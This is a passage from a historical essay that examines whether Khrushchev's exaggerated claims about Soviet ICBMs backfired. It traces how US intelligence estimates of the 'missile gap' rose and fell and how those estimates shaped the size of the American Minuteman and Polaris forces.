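In Mihalka's account, Moscow learned from the defeat that "mere words" would not make up for weakness. The Soviet Union began a massive programme and had over 1,400 ICBM launchers by 1970, about 37 times as many as in mid-1962.

Halpern describes a struggle over Soviet policy that lasted until the spring of 1963, though he admits that his evidence was largely indirect. Most of the military leadership and, apparently, Frol Kozlov, a senior member of the Presidium, wanted more money for the armed forces and heavy industry. Khrushchev wanted to improve the strategic position without damaging economic growth or provoking the West into another round of the arms race. If Halpern is right, Khrushchev had by then come to share the worry behind the backfire view. Khrushchev won, and in March 1964 Halpern judged that he had clearly rejected a radical increase in strategic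 weapons.

Seven months later Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. Either Halpern had misread him or his successors made the choice he had refused. In both cases, the huge force of 1970 is hard to treat as an automatic result of Cuba, because a well-placed analyst could look at Soviet policy a year and a half after the crisis and see no sign that such a force was coming.

Part of the Soviet buildup also had earlier causes. Work on launch pads for the second-generation R-16 missile began in August 1960, before Kennedy's election and long before the bluff collapsed. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) traced Soviet military policy at the time to Khrushchev's plan of January 1960, which cut the army and relied mainly on nuclear and missile forces. A government with that policy was going to buy many missiles anyway.

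Soviet leaders continued to exaggerate in the 1960s when, by Mihalka's account, they made claims for missile defences and mobile missiles that were not ready for service. They seem to have concluded only that it was unwise to exaggerate the number of missiles once the Americans could count them from space, which is a narrower lesson than Mihalka's.

Fred Kaplan, a journalist and historian of nuclear strategy, said on the JFK Library panel that the American decision to build 1,000 ICBMs may have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, but that others think Moscow would have done the same anyway. The Soviet force went well past 1,000, so a wish to match the Americans can't be the whole explanation. Halpern's evidence points to a more general ambition, since Soviet leaders had long felt compelled to rival American military power and thought that looking inferior hurt their foreign policy.

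The bluff was therefore only partly to blame for the cost of the Soviet buildup. It probably made the buildup more urgent by helping to bring on the public exposure of 1961 and the defeat in Cuba. Whether it also made the buildup larger depends on how much the Soviet boasts had increased the American force. If Khrushchev had kept quiet, the Soviet Union would probably still have built a large ICBM force in the 1960s, but the American force it faced might have been smaller.

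## The view that bluffing was a weak state's sensible choice

Khrushchev's boasting looked fairly reasonable from Moscow in 1956, even if silence might have left his country facing a smaller American force. The Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads, while the United States had nearly eleven times as many and bomber bases all around the Soviet border. The warhead figures come from *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, a 1999 essay by Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer who worked on missile guidance. He gives an unusually direct account of why his father bluffed.

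Sergei Khrushchev recalled in an essay that he once asked his father how he could talk of producing missiles like sausages when the country had no more than half a dozen ICBMs. His father laughed and said they were not planning to start a war, so the number didn't matter as long as the Americans thought there were enough for a powerful strike in response. The Arms Control Association quotes another version, from one of Sergei's books, in which the important thing was that Americans "believed in our power". The essay's wording is only about deterring an attack, while the book's would also cover using a reputation for power to win concessions, and Nikita Khrushchev tried to do both.

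Khrushchev's son wrote down both versions some forty years later, but records from the time are consistent with them. Craig and Radchenko found that Khrushchev returned from his September 1959 visit to the United States feeling that even one nuclear explosion in an American city would be too many for Eisenhower. That belief gave him little reason to pay for hundreds of missiles.

### What the money was for

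Khrushchev wanted to spend the money on housing. Ten or more members of a Soviet family might share one room of 150 square feet, and he had begun a huge programme of cheap apartment blocks. His generals and admirals wanted forces to match the American ones, but he told them that the United States was so much richer that the attempt would ruin the Soviet Union and still fail. When they insisted, he shouted that they would leave the country "stark naked".

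The Soviet navy wanted about 130 billion rubles over ten years for a fleet of large surface ships. After a year of argument, Khrushchev asked its commander, Admiral Kuznetsov, whether he could defeat the Americans at sea if he already had all those ships. Kuznetsov said no, and Khrushchev cancelled the fleet and kept the submarines.

Khrushchev was just as sparing with the first ICBM. According to Halpern, he had to choose in 1958 between a large ICBM programme and a large programme of medium-range missiles to aim at Western Europe. He chose the medium-range missiles, and in September 1961 he called Europe a "hostage".

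In December 1959 Khrushchev proposed to the Presidium cutting the armed forces by 1 to 1.5 million men, to fewer than 2.5 million. He argued that nuclear weapons already protected the country and that the economy needed the money. He did not ask for an American cut in return, because he thought a big army would strain the American budget. Nobody in the Presidium objected. Halpern notes that when Khrushchev announced the cut in January 1960, he also claimed to be several years ahead of the United States in the mass production of ICBMs and told the Soviet people that they could be "calm and confident". The boast therefore also helped him explain at home why a country with far fewer soldiers would still be safe.

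### Threats from a man who did not want a war

Craig and Radchenko argue that Khrushchev was determined never to fight a nuclear war, even as he made threats. In 1954 the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, sent Khrushchev an article concluding that massive use of nuclear weapons would annihilate the countries at war. Khrushchev later recalled that he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". By early 1956 he was saying in public that the only alternative to peaceful coexistence was the most destructive war in history.

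Khrushchev seems to have made threats freely because he was sure he would never have to carry them out. In January 1956 he asked a visiting Iranian delegation whether they would find it interesting "to catch several hydrogen bombs", and why they had joined a British-led alliance that invited such an attack. Iran stayed in the alliance. On a visit to England that April, when the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles, he asked his hosts over lunch if they knew how many warheads it would take to wipe out their island, and offered to tell them.

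The Suez crisis persuaded Khrushchev that bluffing worked. In the autumn of 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal. On 5 November Moscow sent letters to London and Paris that hinted at a missile attack, and the next day the British and French agreed to stop. Khrushchev's son Sergei believed in 1999 that the warning had worked. He repeats his father's story, supposedly from Soviet spies, that the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, got out of bed and telephoned Paris in his pyjamas because of the warning. Even if the story is true, it shows only that Eden was alarmed. Craig and Radchenko hold that the campaign failed for reasons unconnected with the threat, and historians usually point to American financial pressure on Britain. Nasser did not give the threat credit either, and Khrushchev was annoyed enough to complain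 to him in a letter.

This weakens the case that bluffing was sensible. One of Khrushchev's main reasons for bluffing was a past success that probably never happened, and he went on citing it for years.

### Mao and the islands

On 23 August 1958, about three weeks after Khrushchev had boasted of his missiles to Mao Zedong, China began shelling islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. China had not told Khrushchev beforehand, and Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States. Craig and Radchenko think Mao was testing the boasts. Khrushchev did not know whether an invasion would follow and lead to a general war.

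Khrushchev sent his foreign minister to Beijing, where Zhou Enlai, the Chinese prime minister, said that China was not counting on Soviet nuclear protection and did not expect Moscow to join in if the Americans bombed it. Khrushchev took this as a test of whether he was a reliable ally. In a draft letter to Mao he wrote that it would be very dangerous if the enemy even suspected that the Soviet commitment was not firm. On 19 September, when he still had no ICBM in service, he told Eisenhower in an open letter that a nuclear attack on China would meet a reply "with the same means".

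Mao's motive is an inference, and Zhou's words suggest that the Chinese doubted the boasts at least as much as they relied on them. Either way, Khrushchev's boasting had led him to make a promise that let another leader decide when he would face a nuclear war. He disliked this, and in 1959 he went back on an agreement to give China a prototype atomic bomb. Relations between the two countries quickly worsened.

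### Berlin and the five per cent

Two months after his letter to Eisenhower, Khrushchev started a crisis of his own with the Berlin ultimatum. He thought the Americans would not risk hundreds of millions of lives for 2.5 million West Berliners, and he put the chance of a general war at about five per cent. The same argument applied to him, because if a war would have killed 200 million people, a five per cent chance of one meant ten million expected deaths, four times the population of West Berlin.

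Khrushchev seems to have felt this. He liked to tell a story about an officer who broke wind at a ball and was so ashamed that he went outside and shot himself. It was rude to spoil the air, Khrushchev would say, but why shoot yourself? He meant that the Americans should not go to war over Berlin. Craig and Radchenko point out that the joke was just as good a reason for Khrushchev not to go to war over it.

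Khrushchev began to retreat from his Berlin ultimatum almost at once. In January 1959 he sent a colleague, Anastas Mikoyan, to Washington to say that the demand was "not an ultimatum". In February he told the Presidium that he could accept some Western troops in the city, and told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the May deadline might as well be in June or August. He revived the ultimatum after meeting Kennedy in June 1961, and again did not carry it out. The Berlin Wall stopped East Germans from leaving, but Western troops stayed in the city.

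This was only partly a failure of the missile bluff. Khrushchev was exaggerating his willingness to fight as well as his missiles. Even with 300 real ICBMs, he would still have faced a war he was determined to avoid. Missile claims, true or false, were a poor way to make the Americans give up something they already held.

### What he got

Time was by far the most valuable thing Khrushchev may have gained. Nobody attacked the Soviet Union while it had almost no ICBMs. But the Americans may not have wanted to attack, and if they had, they would also have had to fear the Soviet bombers that could reach America and the growing number of medium-range missiles that could destroy the cities of America's allies. If Khrushchev was right that Eisenhower would not risk losing a single city, even this force probably deterred him without any boasting. The boasts are most likely to have mattered in 1957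 and 1958, when the medium-range force was not yet large and Khrushchev had little evidence about what Eisenhower would do.

Khrushchev also wanted international standing. His son-in-law Alexei Adzhubei, in an interview held by the National Security Archive, recalled that Khrushchev constantly felt the country should be a superpower like America and wanted to use its rockets and space flights to that end. The main prize was his 1959 visit to the United States. Halpern counts the exchange of visits agreed that year as an achievement of Khrushchev's campaign for a summit, which rested on the claim that the ICBM had changed the balance of power. But the invitation followed directly from the Berlin crisis. In June 1959, after the Berlin deadline had passed, Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower to propose a summit, and in July he told some American visitors that he would be willing to come. Eisenhower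 wanted a wider settlement and invited him. Khrushchev could make trouble in Berlin however many missiles he had, because Soviet troops surrounded the city. Sputnik was also a real source of prestige, and everyone could hear it on the radio.

Kennedy's acceptance of a balance at their Vienna meeting is even harder to credit to the bluff. In the National Park Service interview *Sergei Khrushchev*, Khrushchev's son says Kennedy told his father that the Americans could destroy the Soviet Union many times over. Khrushchev answered that he was less of a cannibal and that once was enough for him, and Kennedy agreed that this made a balance. The son puts the Soviet force at about six missiles with three-megaton warheads, which might have killed 10 or 20 million people. He was not in the room, and the story has probably been embellished in retelling. If it is roughly right, though, Kennedy accepted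 a balance four months after his defence secretary had said that any missile gap was in America's favour, so he would have been responding to the small force that existed.

The last possible gain from the bluff is Western caution. Halpern credits Soviet power with discouraging the West from intervening in Hungary in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed an uprising there, and from knocking down the Berlin Wall. Hungary came almost a year before the first successful ICBM test, so the missile claims had nothing to do with Western restraint there. In Berlin, the Soviet army had a huge local advantage, and the wall did not stop the Western powers from reaching their part of the city. But Halpern also notes that Soviet power failed to keep American nuclear weapons out of European bases in the 1950s.

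The bluff brought Khrushchev doubtful gains, and it also led him to misread the Americans without noticing. He had spent years encouraging them to believe in a Soviet lead, but when their columnists and politicians wrote about a great one, he knew that it was nonsense and concluded that militarists in Washington were making it up. Journalists, he said, "write about what the government thinks", so he took the claims as a sign of hostility.

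### Germany's show of air power

Nazi Germany is the best-known earlier case of a state that exaggerated its new weapons to make stronger neighbours hesitate, and Mihalka treats Khrushchev's policy as very similar. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force. In March 1935 the German government announced that it had one, and that the air force was stronger than Britain's.

German officials had to make their air force look stronger than it was. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how they repainted Ju 52 transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays, alongside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. At air shows they exhibited a hand-built version of the Do 17, a fast bomber, with better engines than the ones that went to the squadrons. They also gave the American aviator Charles Lindbergh a tour of their factories, and he told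 Allied officials that Germany was too strong for Britain and France to fight. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, held that view when he went to the Munich conference of September 1938, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

The French seem to have been the more frightened. Their air force's chief of staff came back from a German display in August 1938 and advised that his planes would last barely two weeks. That month, fewer than half of Germany's bombers were fit to fly, and only 378 of an authorised 1,409 bomber crews were fully trained. In September, the German general responsible for an air war against Britain warned that he could not destroy the country with the means he had.

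*The German Air Force*, a 1939 journal article, judged that claims of German air superiority had "played their part" in forming opinion over Munich. That seems about right, because British leaders also dreaded another war like the last one and would have hesitated to fight even a weaker air force. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the cabinet that he could not justify an action that would cause such untold suffering, although by late September the British service chiefs expected to win in the end.

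Germany's exaggeration also helped push Britain to rearm. In *The Ultimate Enemy*, Wark found that British intelligence first badly underestimated German rearmament and then wildly overestimated it. The lower figures the Germans later circulated did not stop British rearmament. By the spring of 1939 British factories were turning out almost as many aircraft as German ones, and in 1940 they produced more. By then, Hitler's conduct had given Britain better reasons to build than any estimate had.

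Hitler's position was only partly similar to Khrushchev's. Hitler meant to fight, and he was building a large air force that would soon make much of his boast true. He needed his neighbours to hesitate for three or four years. Khrushchev did not intend to fight, had put off building the missiles, and faced an opponent far richer than Britain. He needed Americans to keep believing him until a second generation of missiles was ready, and he had no date by which he could secure what he wanted and stop bluffing.

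### The other choices

A crash missile programme would have been worse than the bluff. It would have spent housing money on many R-7s, which were slow to launch and exposed to attack, and it would have given the Americans a real Soviet force to outbuild. Khrushchev was right to refuse, and this is the strongest argument for calling his policy sensible.

Telling the truth about his small deterrent would have been risky for Khrushchev, since in 1960 it consisted of two exposed launch pads. Sergei Khrushchev says that his father rejected Eisenhower's "open skies" plan in 1955 because he feared the Americans would discover how weak the Soviet Union was and might attack before it grew stronger. The same fear kept him from answering when Kennedy suggested a joint flight to the moon in 1961. In February 1960 he proposed to the Presidium that they offer to destroy all ballistic missiles, and called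 the proposal "completely sincere", but no American government would have accepted such a deal without inspectors, who would have exposed Soviet weakness. By 1963, when he had several dozen of the newer R-16 missiles, he thought that everyone would benefit if the Americans knew about them.

Khrushchev's remaining option was to say nothing about how many ICBMs he was building. He could still have announced his tests, launched his satellites, and pointed to the medium-range missiles he did have. American planners would still have had to allow for launch pads they had not found, and this uncertainty protected the few real ones as well as any boast did. Mihalka observes that a state which only wants to guarantee that an attacker will suffer gains something by exaggerating, but would gain more by persuading its opponent to limit the opponent's nuclear forces. Khrushchev's speeches worked against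 such limits, and even his son admits that they made it easier for the American military to get money.

By staying silent about his missiles, Khrushchev would have given up some leverage over Berlin and a convenient argument for cutting the army. But the leverage gained him nothing in Berlin, and he soon halted the army cut. Silence would not have calmed the Americans completely, because they knew about Sputnik and could not see inside the Soviet Union. Still, it was probably the better policy from November 1958, when he began making demands while claiming that the missiles were in production. His best defence is that he could not have known how readily the Americans would believe him.

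## The view that the gap was made in the United States

Americans readily believed Khrushchev partly because their own intelligence officers had expected a huge Soviet force before he began boasting about missiles. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, Fred Kaplan argues that the missile gap was the bomber gap under a new name. In 1956, US intelligence agencies had projected that the Soviets would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. When that forecast proved wrong, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence essentially changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

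The bomber figure had looked scientific because Air Force analysts measured the floor space of the Moscow plant that built the Bison and assumed two shifts of workers, rising efficiency and, later, a second plant. American targeting studies also suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit all their presumed targets.

Then a group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor examined the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The plant was building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The dispute continued until the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik. Both sides could now agree that Moscow had switched from bombers to missiles, without giving up the belief that it wanted a force of about that size.

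Kaplan may be making too much of the matching numbers, since 500 is a round figure that analysts could have picked twice. But the declassified estimates support his larger point that the figure was not based on evidence of Soviet missile production.

### What the agencies forecast

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957) contained the agencies' first full timetable. They expected ten Soviet prototype missiles to be in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958) moved the first ten to 1959, the 100 to 1960, and the 500 to 1961 or at the latest 1962.

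These figures measured capacity, meaning how quickly Soviet industry could build missiles and launch sites, and how quickly the army could train crews, if the leadership wanted them. In a footnote to the 1958 estimate, the analysts warned that they had chosen 100 and 500 "arbitrarily" to measure this capacity, and that the numbers did not represent probable stockpiles. But in the main text they wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable force as early as practicable. A busy reader who combined that statement with the figures would expect 500 missiles.

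| Estimate | Whose forecast | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Launchers later known |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 (SNIE 11-10-57) | All agencies | 100 between mid-1959 and mid-1960; 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 4 in mid-1960; 38 in mid-1962 |
| August 1958 (NIE 11-5-58) | All agencies | 100 in 1960; 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 4 in mid-1960; 4 in mid-1961; 38 in mid-1962 |
| November 1959 (NIE 11-5-59) | All agencies | About 10 by 1 January 1960 | 1 |
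| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | Most agencies | 35 in mid-1960; 140–200 in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | 4; 4; 91 |
| February 1960, dissent | Air Force | 185 in mid-1961; 640 in mid-1963 | 4; 91 |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | CIA director | 150 in mid-1961; 400 in mid-1963 | 4; 91 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 in mid-1961; 700 in mid-1963 | 4; 91 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 in mid-1961; 200 in mid-1963 | 4; 91 |
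| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | Majority | 50–100 in mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | Most agencies | 10–25 at that date | 4 |

Most of the later figures come from the CIA history in Bird and Bird. Its count of four launchers in mid-1960 probably includes the two pads at the Tyuratam test range, because Plesetsk had only two at the time. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two estimates counted missiles at finished sites and the later ones mostly counted launchers, but the early forecasts were far off by any method of counting.

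The August 1960 forecasts for 1963 come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, and those for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

### Gates changes the basis

In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new secretary of defense, told a House committee that there was no missile gap. He explained that intelligence analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. He had drawn on the CIA's new estimate, according to notes in the CIA's *Testimony for the Senate Aeronautical and Space Sciences Committee*.

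Many senators thought this was a trick. A year earlier Gates's predecessor, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviets could soon have three missiles for every American one. Now, in an election year, the administration had lowered its estimate of the threat by changing the yardstick. At a closed hearing on 29 January, Senator Lyndon Johnson said his committees wanted to know why. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, answered that his analysts had also learned more about the Soviet programme.

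Dulles had a reasonable case. The previous August, a panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had reviewed the evidence for him. It had expected the Soviets to have made 30 to 40 ICBM test flights by then, but they had made 25. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, not as a crash effort, a judgment about Soviet intentions based on Soviet actions.

The analysts knew that the pace was deliberate, but not how many missiles the Soviet Union planned to have. They had no direct evidence of Soviet plans, as they admitted in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), so they tried to work out what a Soviet planner would need. They listed the American bomber bases, command posts and unprotected missile sites that shorter-range missiles could not reach, and calculated how many ICBMs on launchers would almost certainly do severe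 damage to all of them in mid-1961. The answer was 225 with the best missile performance consistent with the evidence, and 470 with the worst. Adding the protected missile sites and naval bases raised the requirement to between 480 and 1,340.

The analysts thought 480 would require a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They settled on 140 to 200 for mid-1961. According to the CIA history, the lower figure matched the output of one factory and the higher that of two.

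The change that Gates announced was therefore smaller than it sounded. The agencies no longer considered only what Soviet industry could do, but they used an American list of targets to make up for what they didn't know, and their estimate was still 35 to 50 times too high. They assumed that Khrushchev wanted to be able to destroy Strategic Air Command on the ground. But he thought a handful of missiles would be enough to frighten Eisenhower, which was fewer than any calculation based on American airfields could have produced.

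### Who gained from a high number

In February 1960 the Air Force dissented over Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not be content with deterrence or the ability to pre-empt an American attack. His figure for mid-1961, 185 launchers, was within the agreed range of 140 to 200, but he expected 640 by mid-1963, while most agencies expected 350 to 450. The Air Force ran the American bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for buying more of both. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest figures. In August 1960 the three services, using the same evidence, differed by a factor of four over how many missiles the Soviet Union would have the following summer.

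Companies and politicians also had an interest in the gap. Kaplan writes that Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas ICBM, told Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington was a Democratic senator with presidential hopes, and Lanphier had been his aide when he was secretary of the Air Force. On 6 August Symington brought Lanphier to Dulles, who heard from him that CIA staff were misleading their director and that the true number was far higher than six. The CIA did not give way, and two weeks later the agencies agreed that there had been at least four long-range test flights and possibly six.

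The agencies' interests explain the differences among their estimates better than the error they shared. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet its director's forecast for mid-1961 was 150, much closer to the Air Force's 200 than to the actual number. The State Department also leaned high. The Army and Navy, which came closest, had their own reasons for wanting a small number.

The estimates of the 1960s also count against greed as the main cause. In that decade the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had overestimated them before, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. The Air Force still wanted missiles, so it seems more likely that analysts who had badly overestimated the Soviet force became wary of doing so again.

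### The public gap

The fear reached the public through leaks. In the spring of 1957, before the first successful Soviet ICBM test, Eisenhower set up a committee of private citizens to study civil defence. Its first chairman was H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found RAND. The committee widened its task, and in November, a month after Sputnik, it gave Eisenhower a secret report warning that Soviet ICBMs might leave Strategic Air Command almost completely vulnerable by 1959. Newspapers reported its main points before the end of the year. Eisenhower refused to publish it, and Symington became the loudest of those demanding its release.

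The Gaither report is good evidence for the view that the gap was made in the United States, because the committee began work before Khrushchev had an ICBM to boast about. But its members based their account of the threat on official intelligence, and Kaplan thinks they could not have known how little evidence supported it.

Well-informed people could push the figures up out of honest caution. In *Memorandum From Briber to Killian*, Briber told the White House that the chemist George Kistiakowsky, later Eisenhower's science adviser, thought an official estimate left too conservative an impression. Kistiakowsky feared that readers would remember ten Soviet missiles in 1959 and miss a later phrase, "ten or more, but less than 100", for which he was responsible. He was otherwise fairly satisfied, because the estimate fitted the Gaither committee's view that 1960 to 1962 would be the dangerous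 years.

In August 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop told his readers to expect 100 Soviet ICBMs in 1959, 500 in 1960, 1,000 in 1961 and 2,000 in 1963. His date for 500 missiles was at least a year earlier than the agencies' date. He also presented his figures as a forecast, while the agencies had estimated only how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. Senator John F. Kennedy of Massachusetts raised the missile gap in a speech to the Senate the same month.

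### Eisenhower's silence

Eisenhower thought the alarm was exaggerated, but he would not show the public why. Publishing U-2 photographs would have meant admitting that American aircraft were crossing Soviet territory, which would have humiliated Khrushchev and probably ended the flights. This reason became much weaker on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2.

The photographs did not prove that he was right, a second difficulty that writers who blame his silence tend to overlook. In the spring of 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected ICBM sites and could confirm only Tyuratam, the test range. It listed no site as probable and four as possible, including Plesetsk, where the real missiles were. Twelve more were undetermined, and the rest were doubtful or could be ruled out.

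Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, had asked American contractors what a missile programme involves. He reckoned that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. His analysts saw no trace of them, which should have worried anyone who believed in a large force. But U-2s had not photographed large parts of the country, and the missiles could have been there. In August 1959, Hyland (1959) advised Dulles that high-altitude photography was the only reliable way to find the sites, and asked for more pictures of the railways. The U-2 shot down the following May was heading for Plesetsk.

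The Air Force, by contrast, concluded from the same blank areas that the search was missing a large programme. It kept its own long list of suspected sites and was slow to share it. The chairman of the interagency missile committee, an Air Force colonel, had to demand the evidence from his own service.

Even if Eisenhower had published every photograph, the Air Force could have said that the missiles were somewhere else, and his own agencies were telling him to expect at least 140 of them by mid-1961. Publishing the photographs would have let the public know that nobody had found an operational base, but it would not have settled the argument. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, Eisenhower said that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap showed every sign of being another.

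### How the number fell

Corona satellites supplied the missing coverage, but the analysts also needed a reason for the Soviets to test a missile for years and then hardly deploy it. They got one in 1961, when test flights in February and March showed that a new missile, the R-16, was on its way, and Penkovsky's report that the Soviet programme was mostly bluff reached them in May. Looking back over three years of urgent searching, Inlow concluded that the evidence for production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

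Even so, the agencies were slow to lower their estimate. In June 1961 the majority still put the force at 50 to 100 launchers, while the Army and Navy said "a few" and the Air Force said at least 120. A paper from that summer, published by the State Department, called 50 to 100 "probably too high". Satellite photographs taken in June and July revealed two ICBM complexes. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* records that in September the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25. Four days later Alsop, who three years earlier had predicted a thousand Soviet missiles for 1961, reported the new estimate in his column and told readers that there were well under 50.

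### Did Soviet statements move the numbers?

The American estimates fell as Khrushchev's boasts grew, the opposite of what we would expect if the boasts had driven them. The agencies agreed on 500 missiles in December 1957, almost a year before he first claimed to be producing any. In November 1958, the month of that claim, they slowed the timetable, judging that the build-up to 500 would probably take three years. By February 1960 they expected only 250 to 350 launchers in mid-1962, and by June 1961 only 100 to 200. During those years Khrushchev went from claiming production to claiming superiority. The slow pace of Soviet testing affected the forecasts more than his claims did.

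Soviet statements did affect the estimates, though the clearest example is a small one. Late in 1958 Usachev, a Soviet delegate to a Geneva conference on surprise attack, told an American over dinner that Soviet ICBMs were in mass production and that there were already bases "in more than token number". A year earlier he had said that the Soviet Union had enough ICBMs to destroy the United States. The CIA's *Recent Soviet Statements on ICBM Capability* (1959) records both remarks. In November 1958 the agencies had called it "extremely unlikely" that the Soviets would have even a few usable missiles that year. In December, after considering what Soviet officials had said at Geneva and elsewhere, they changed this to "unlikely", according to the CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959). The change made no practical difference because the year was almost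 over, but it shows that analysts revised a judgment because of a Soviet boast.

They had some reason to take Soviet statements seriously. Moscow's announcement of its first ICBM test in August 1957 was true, and the agencies observed that December that such statements had generally rested on real performance or assured capability. This record of truthfulness about tests made it easier for Moscow to deceive people about production.

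Khrushchev's boasts probably mattered most on the question of production. In a CIA paper of June 1959, written after studying Soviet claims, Proctor and Inlow accepted as fact that mass production of ICBMs had begun. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1959), issued in November, was more careful. The agencies had no hard evidence of production, and they allowed for propaganda and for different meanings of "serial production", but they still found Khrushchev's statements "not inconsistent" with a decision to start tooling up. By August 1960 they thought that production had probably begun in early 1959, when Khrushchev announced it. The Army objected that nobody had seen signs of more missiles than the test programme needed. It also complained that the other agencies treated this absence of evidence as insufficient, although the Army considered it the most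 important thing they knew.

People who heard the same speeches judged Soviet missile strength differently. The U.S. Army's and Air Force's forecasts were far apart. The British shared much of the American intelligence and supplied pilots for two U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, but their Joint Intelligence Committee was generally calmer about Soviet ICBMs than Washington was. Britain was already within reach of shorter-range missiles, so the number of ICBMs mattered less to its safety, and no British service had a large ICBM force to pay for. The comparison can't separate those two reasons, but it suggests that the boasts alone were not enough to produce a missile gap.

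Bird and Bird attribute the gap to a combination of Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive announcements and genuine test successes, and say that the propaganda found a receptive American audience. This explanation is better than the view that the Americans simply fooled themselves, because the causes reinforced each other. An analyst who believed that Soviet factories were producing missiles would take a photograph that showed none to mean that the missiles were elsewhere. Without Khrushchev's claims about production, the Army's objection would have been harder to dismiss, and the estimates might have come down sooner.

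American estimates of the Soviet missile force would still have been too high if Khrushchev had said nothing after 1957. The CIA history says that the strongest evidence for a large force was the continued testing of the R-7, and those tests were real. Together with Soviet secrecy and American assumptions about what Moscow wanted, they would probably have produced a forecast of at least dozens of missiles. Khrushchev's boasts did not create the high estimates, but they helped keep them high and gave politicians something to quote.

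### What Kennedy was told

Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy twice during the 1960 campaign, in July and in September. Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department. A frank answer would have told Kennedy that the agencies disagreed, not that there was no gap, though critics have called Dulles's reply evasive. The Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have 50 ICBMs in mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200. Kaplan reports that American plans in late 1957 called for 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. Compared with that schedule, the CIA's figure meant a gap of 85 missiles and the Air Force's a gap of 135, while the Army and Navy's figure would put the United States slightly ahead.

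Kennedy could therefore campaign on the missile gap without contradicting the CIA's central forecast. But he had reason to be less certain than he sounded, because Gates had denied the gap in January and two of the three services thought the Soviet force would be small.

Historians disagree about whether Kennedy believed in the missile gap or merely found it useful. In the spring of 1963 he asked his adviser McGeorge Bundy for a history of how the episode had come about. The request suggests that he thought he had been misled, although he also expected to run again in 1964 and would have wanted an answer ready.

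## Whether the feared gap set the size of the American missile force

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. Whether Khrushchev's bluff backfired depends largely on how many of these missiles the United States would have built without the fear of a Soviet lead.

### From 540 Minutemen to 1,000

Eisenhower left a large missile programme. In January 1961 his administration set a goal of 540 Minutemen by mid-1964 and authorised 19 Polaris submarines, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to the State Department's published records on Kennedy's defence policy. At 16 missiles each, the submarines would carry 304. The Air Force had already requested 805 Minutemen, according to a Navy paper from about December 1960 held by the National Security Archive.

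Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, made his first changes within weeks. He brought the schedule for five Polaris submarines forward by ten months, and on 20 February he asked for about $2 billion more for defence. He also proposed enough new factory capacity to double Minuteman production if that later seemed necessary.

McNamara's reasons, set out in a budget review published by the Office of the Historian, had little to do with the number of Soviet missiles. He wrote that deterrence did not depend on comparing numbers before an attack, "except in a most indirect way". He worried that American retaliation relied almost entirely on bombers at about 60 bases, and that the two-thirds of the bombers not on alert had no protection in normal times. Wohlstetter had raised the same problem in 1958. Submarines were a good solution because they could hide at sea.

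But the inflated estimates were important indirectly, because they probably made the problem look more urgent than it was. Four Soviet missiles could not have destroyed 60 bases, so McNamara's worry made sense only if the Soviet Union had many more missiles or soon would.

The largest increase came in the autumn. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House shortly after 23 September 1961, proposed 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles by mid-1967. A hundred of the Minuteman missiles were to travel on railway cars, a version that never entered service.

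| Stage | Minuteman | Polaris submarines (missiles) | Estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
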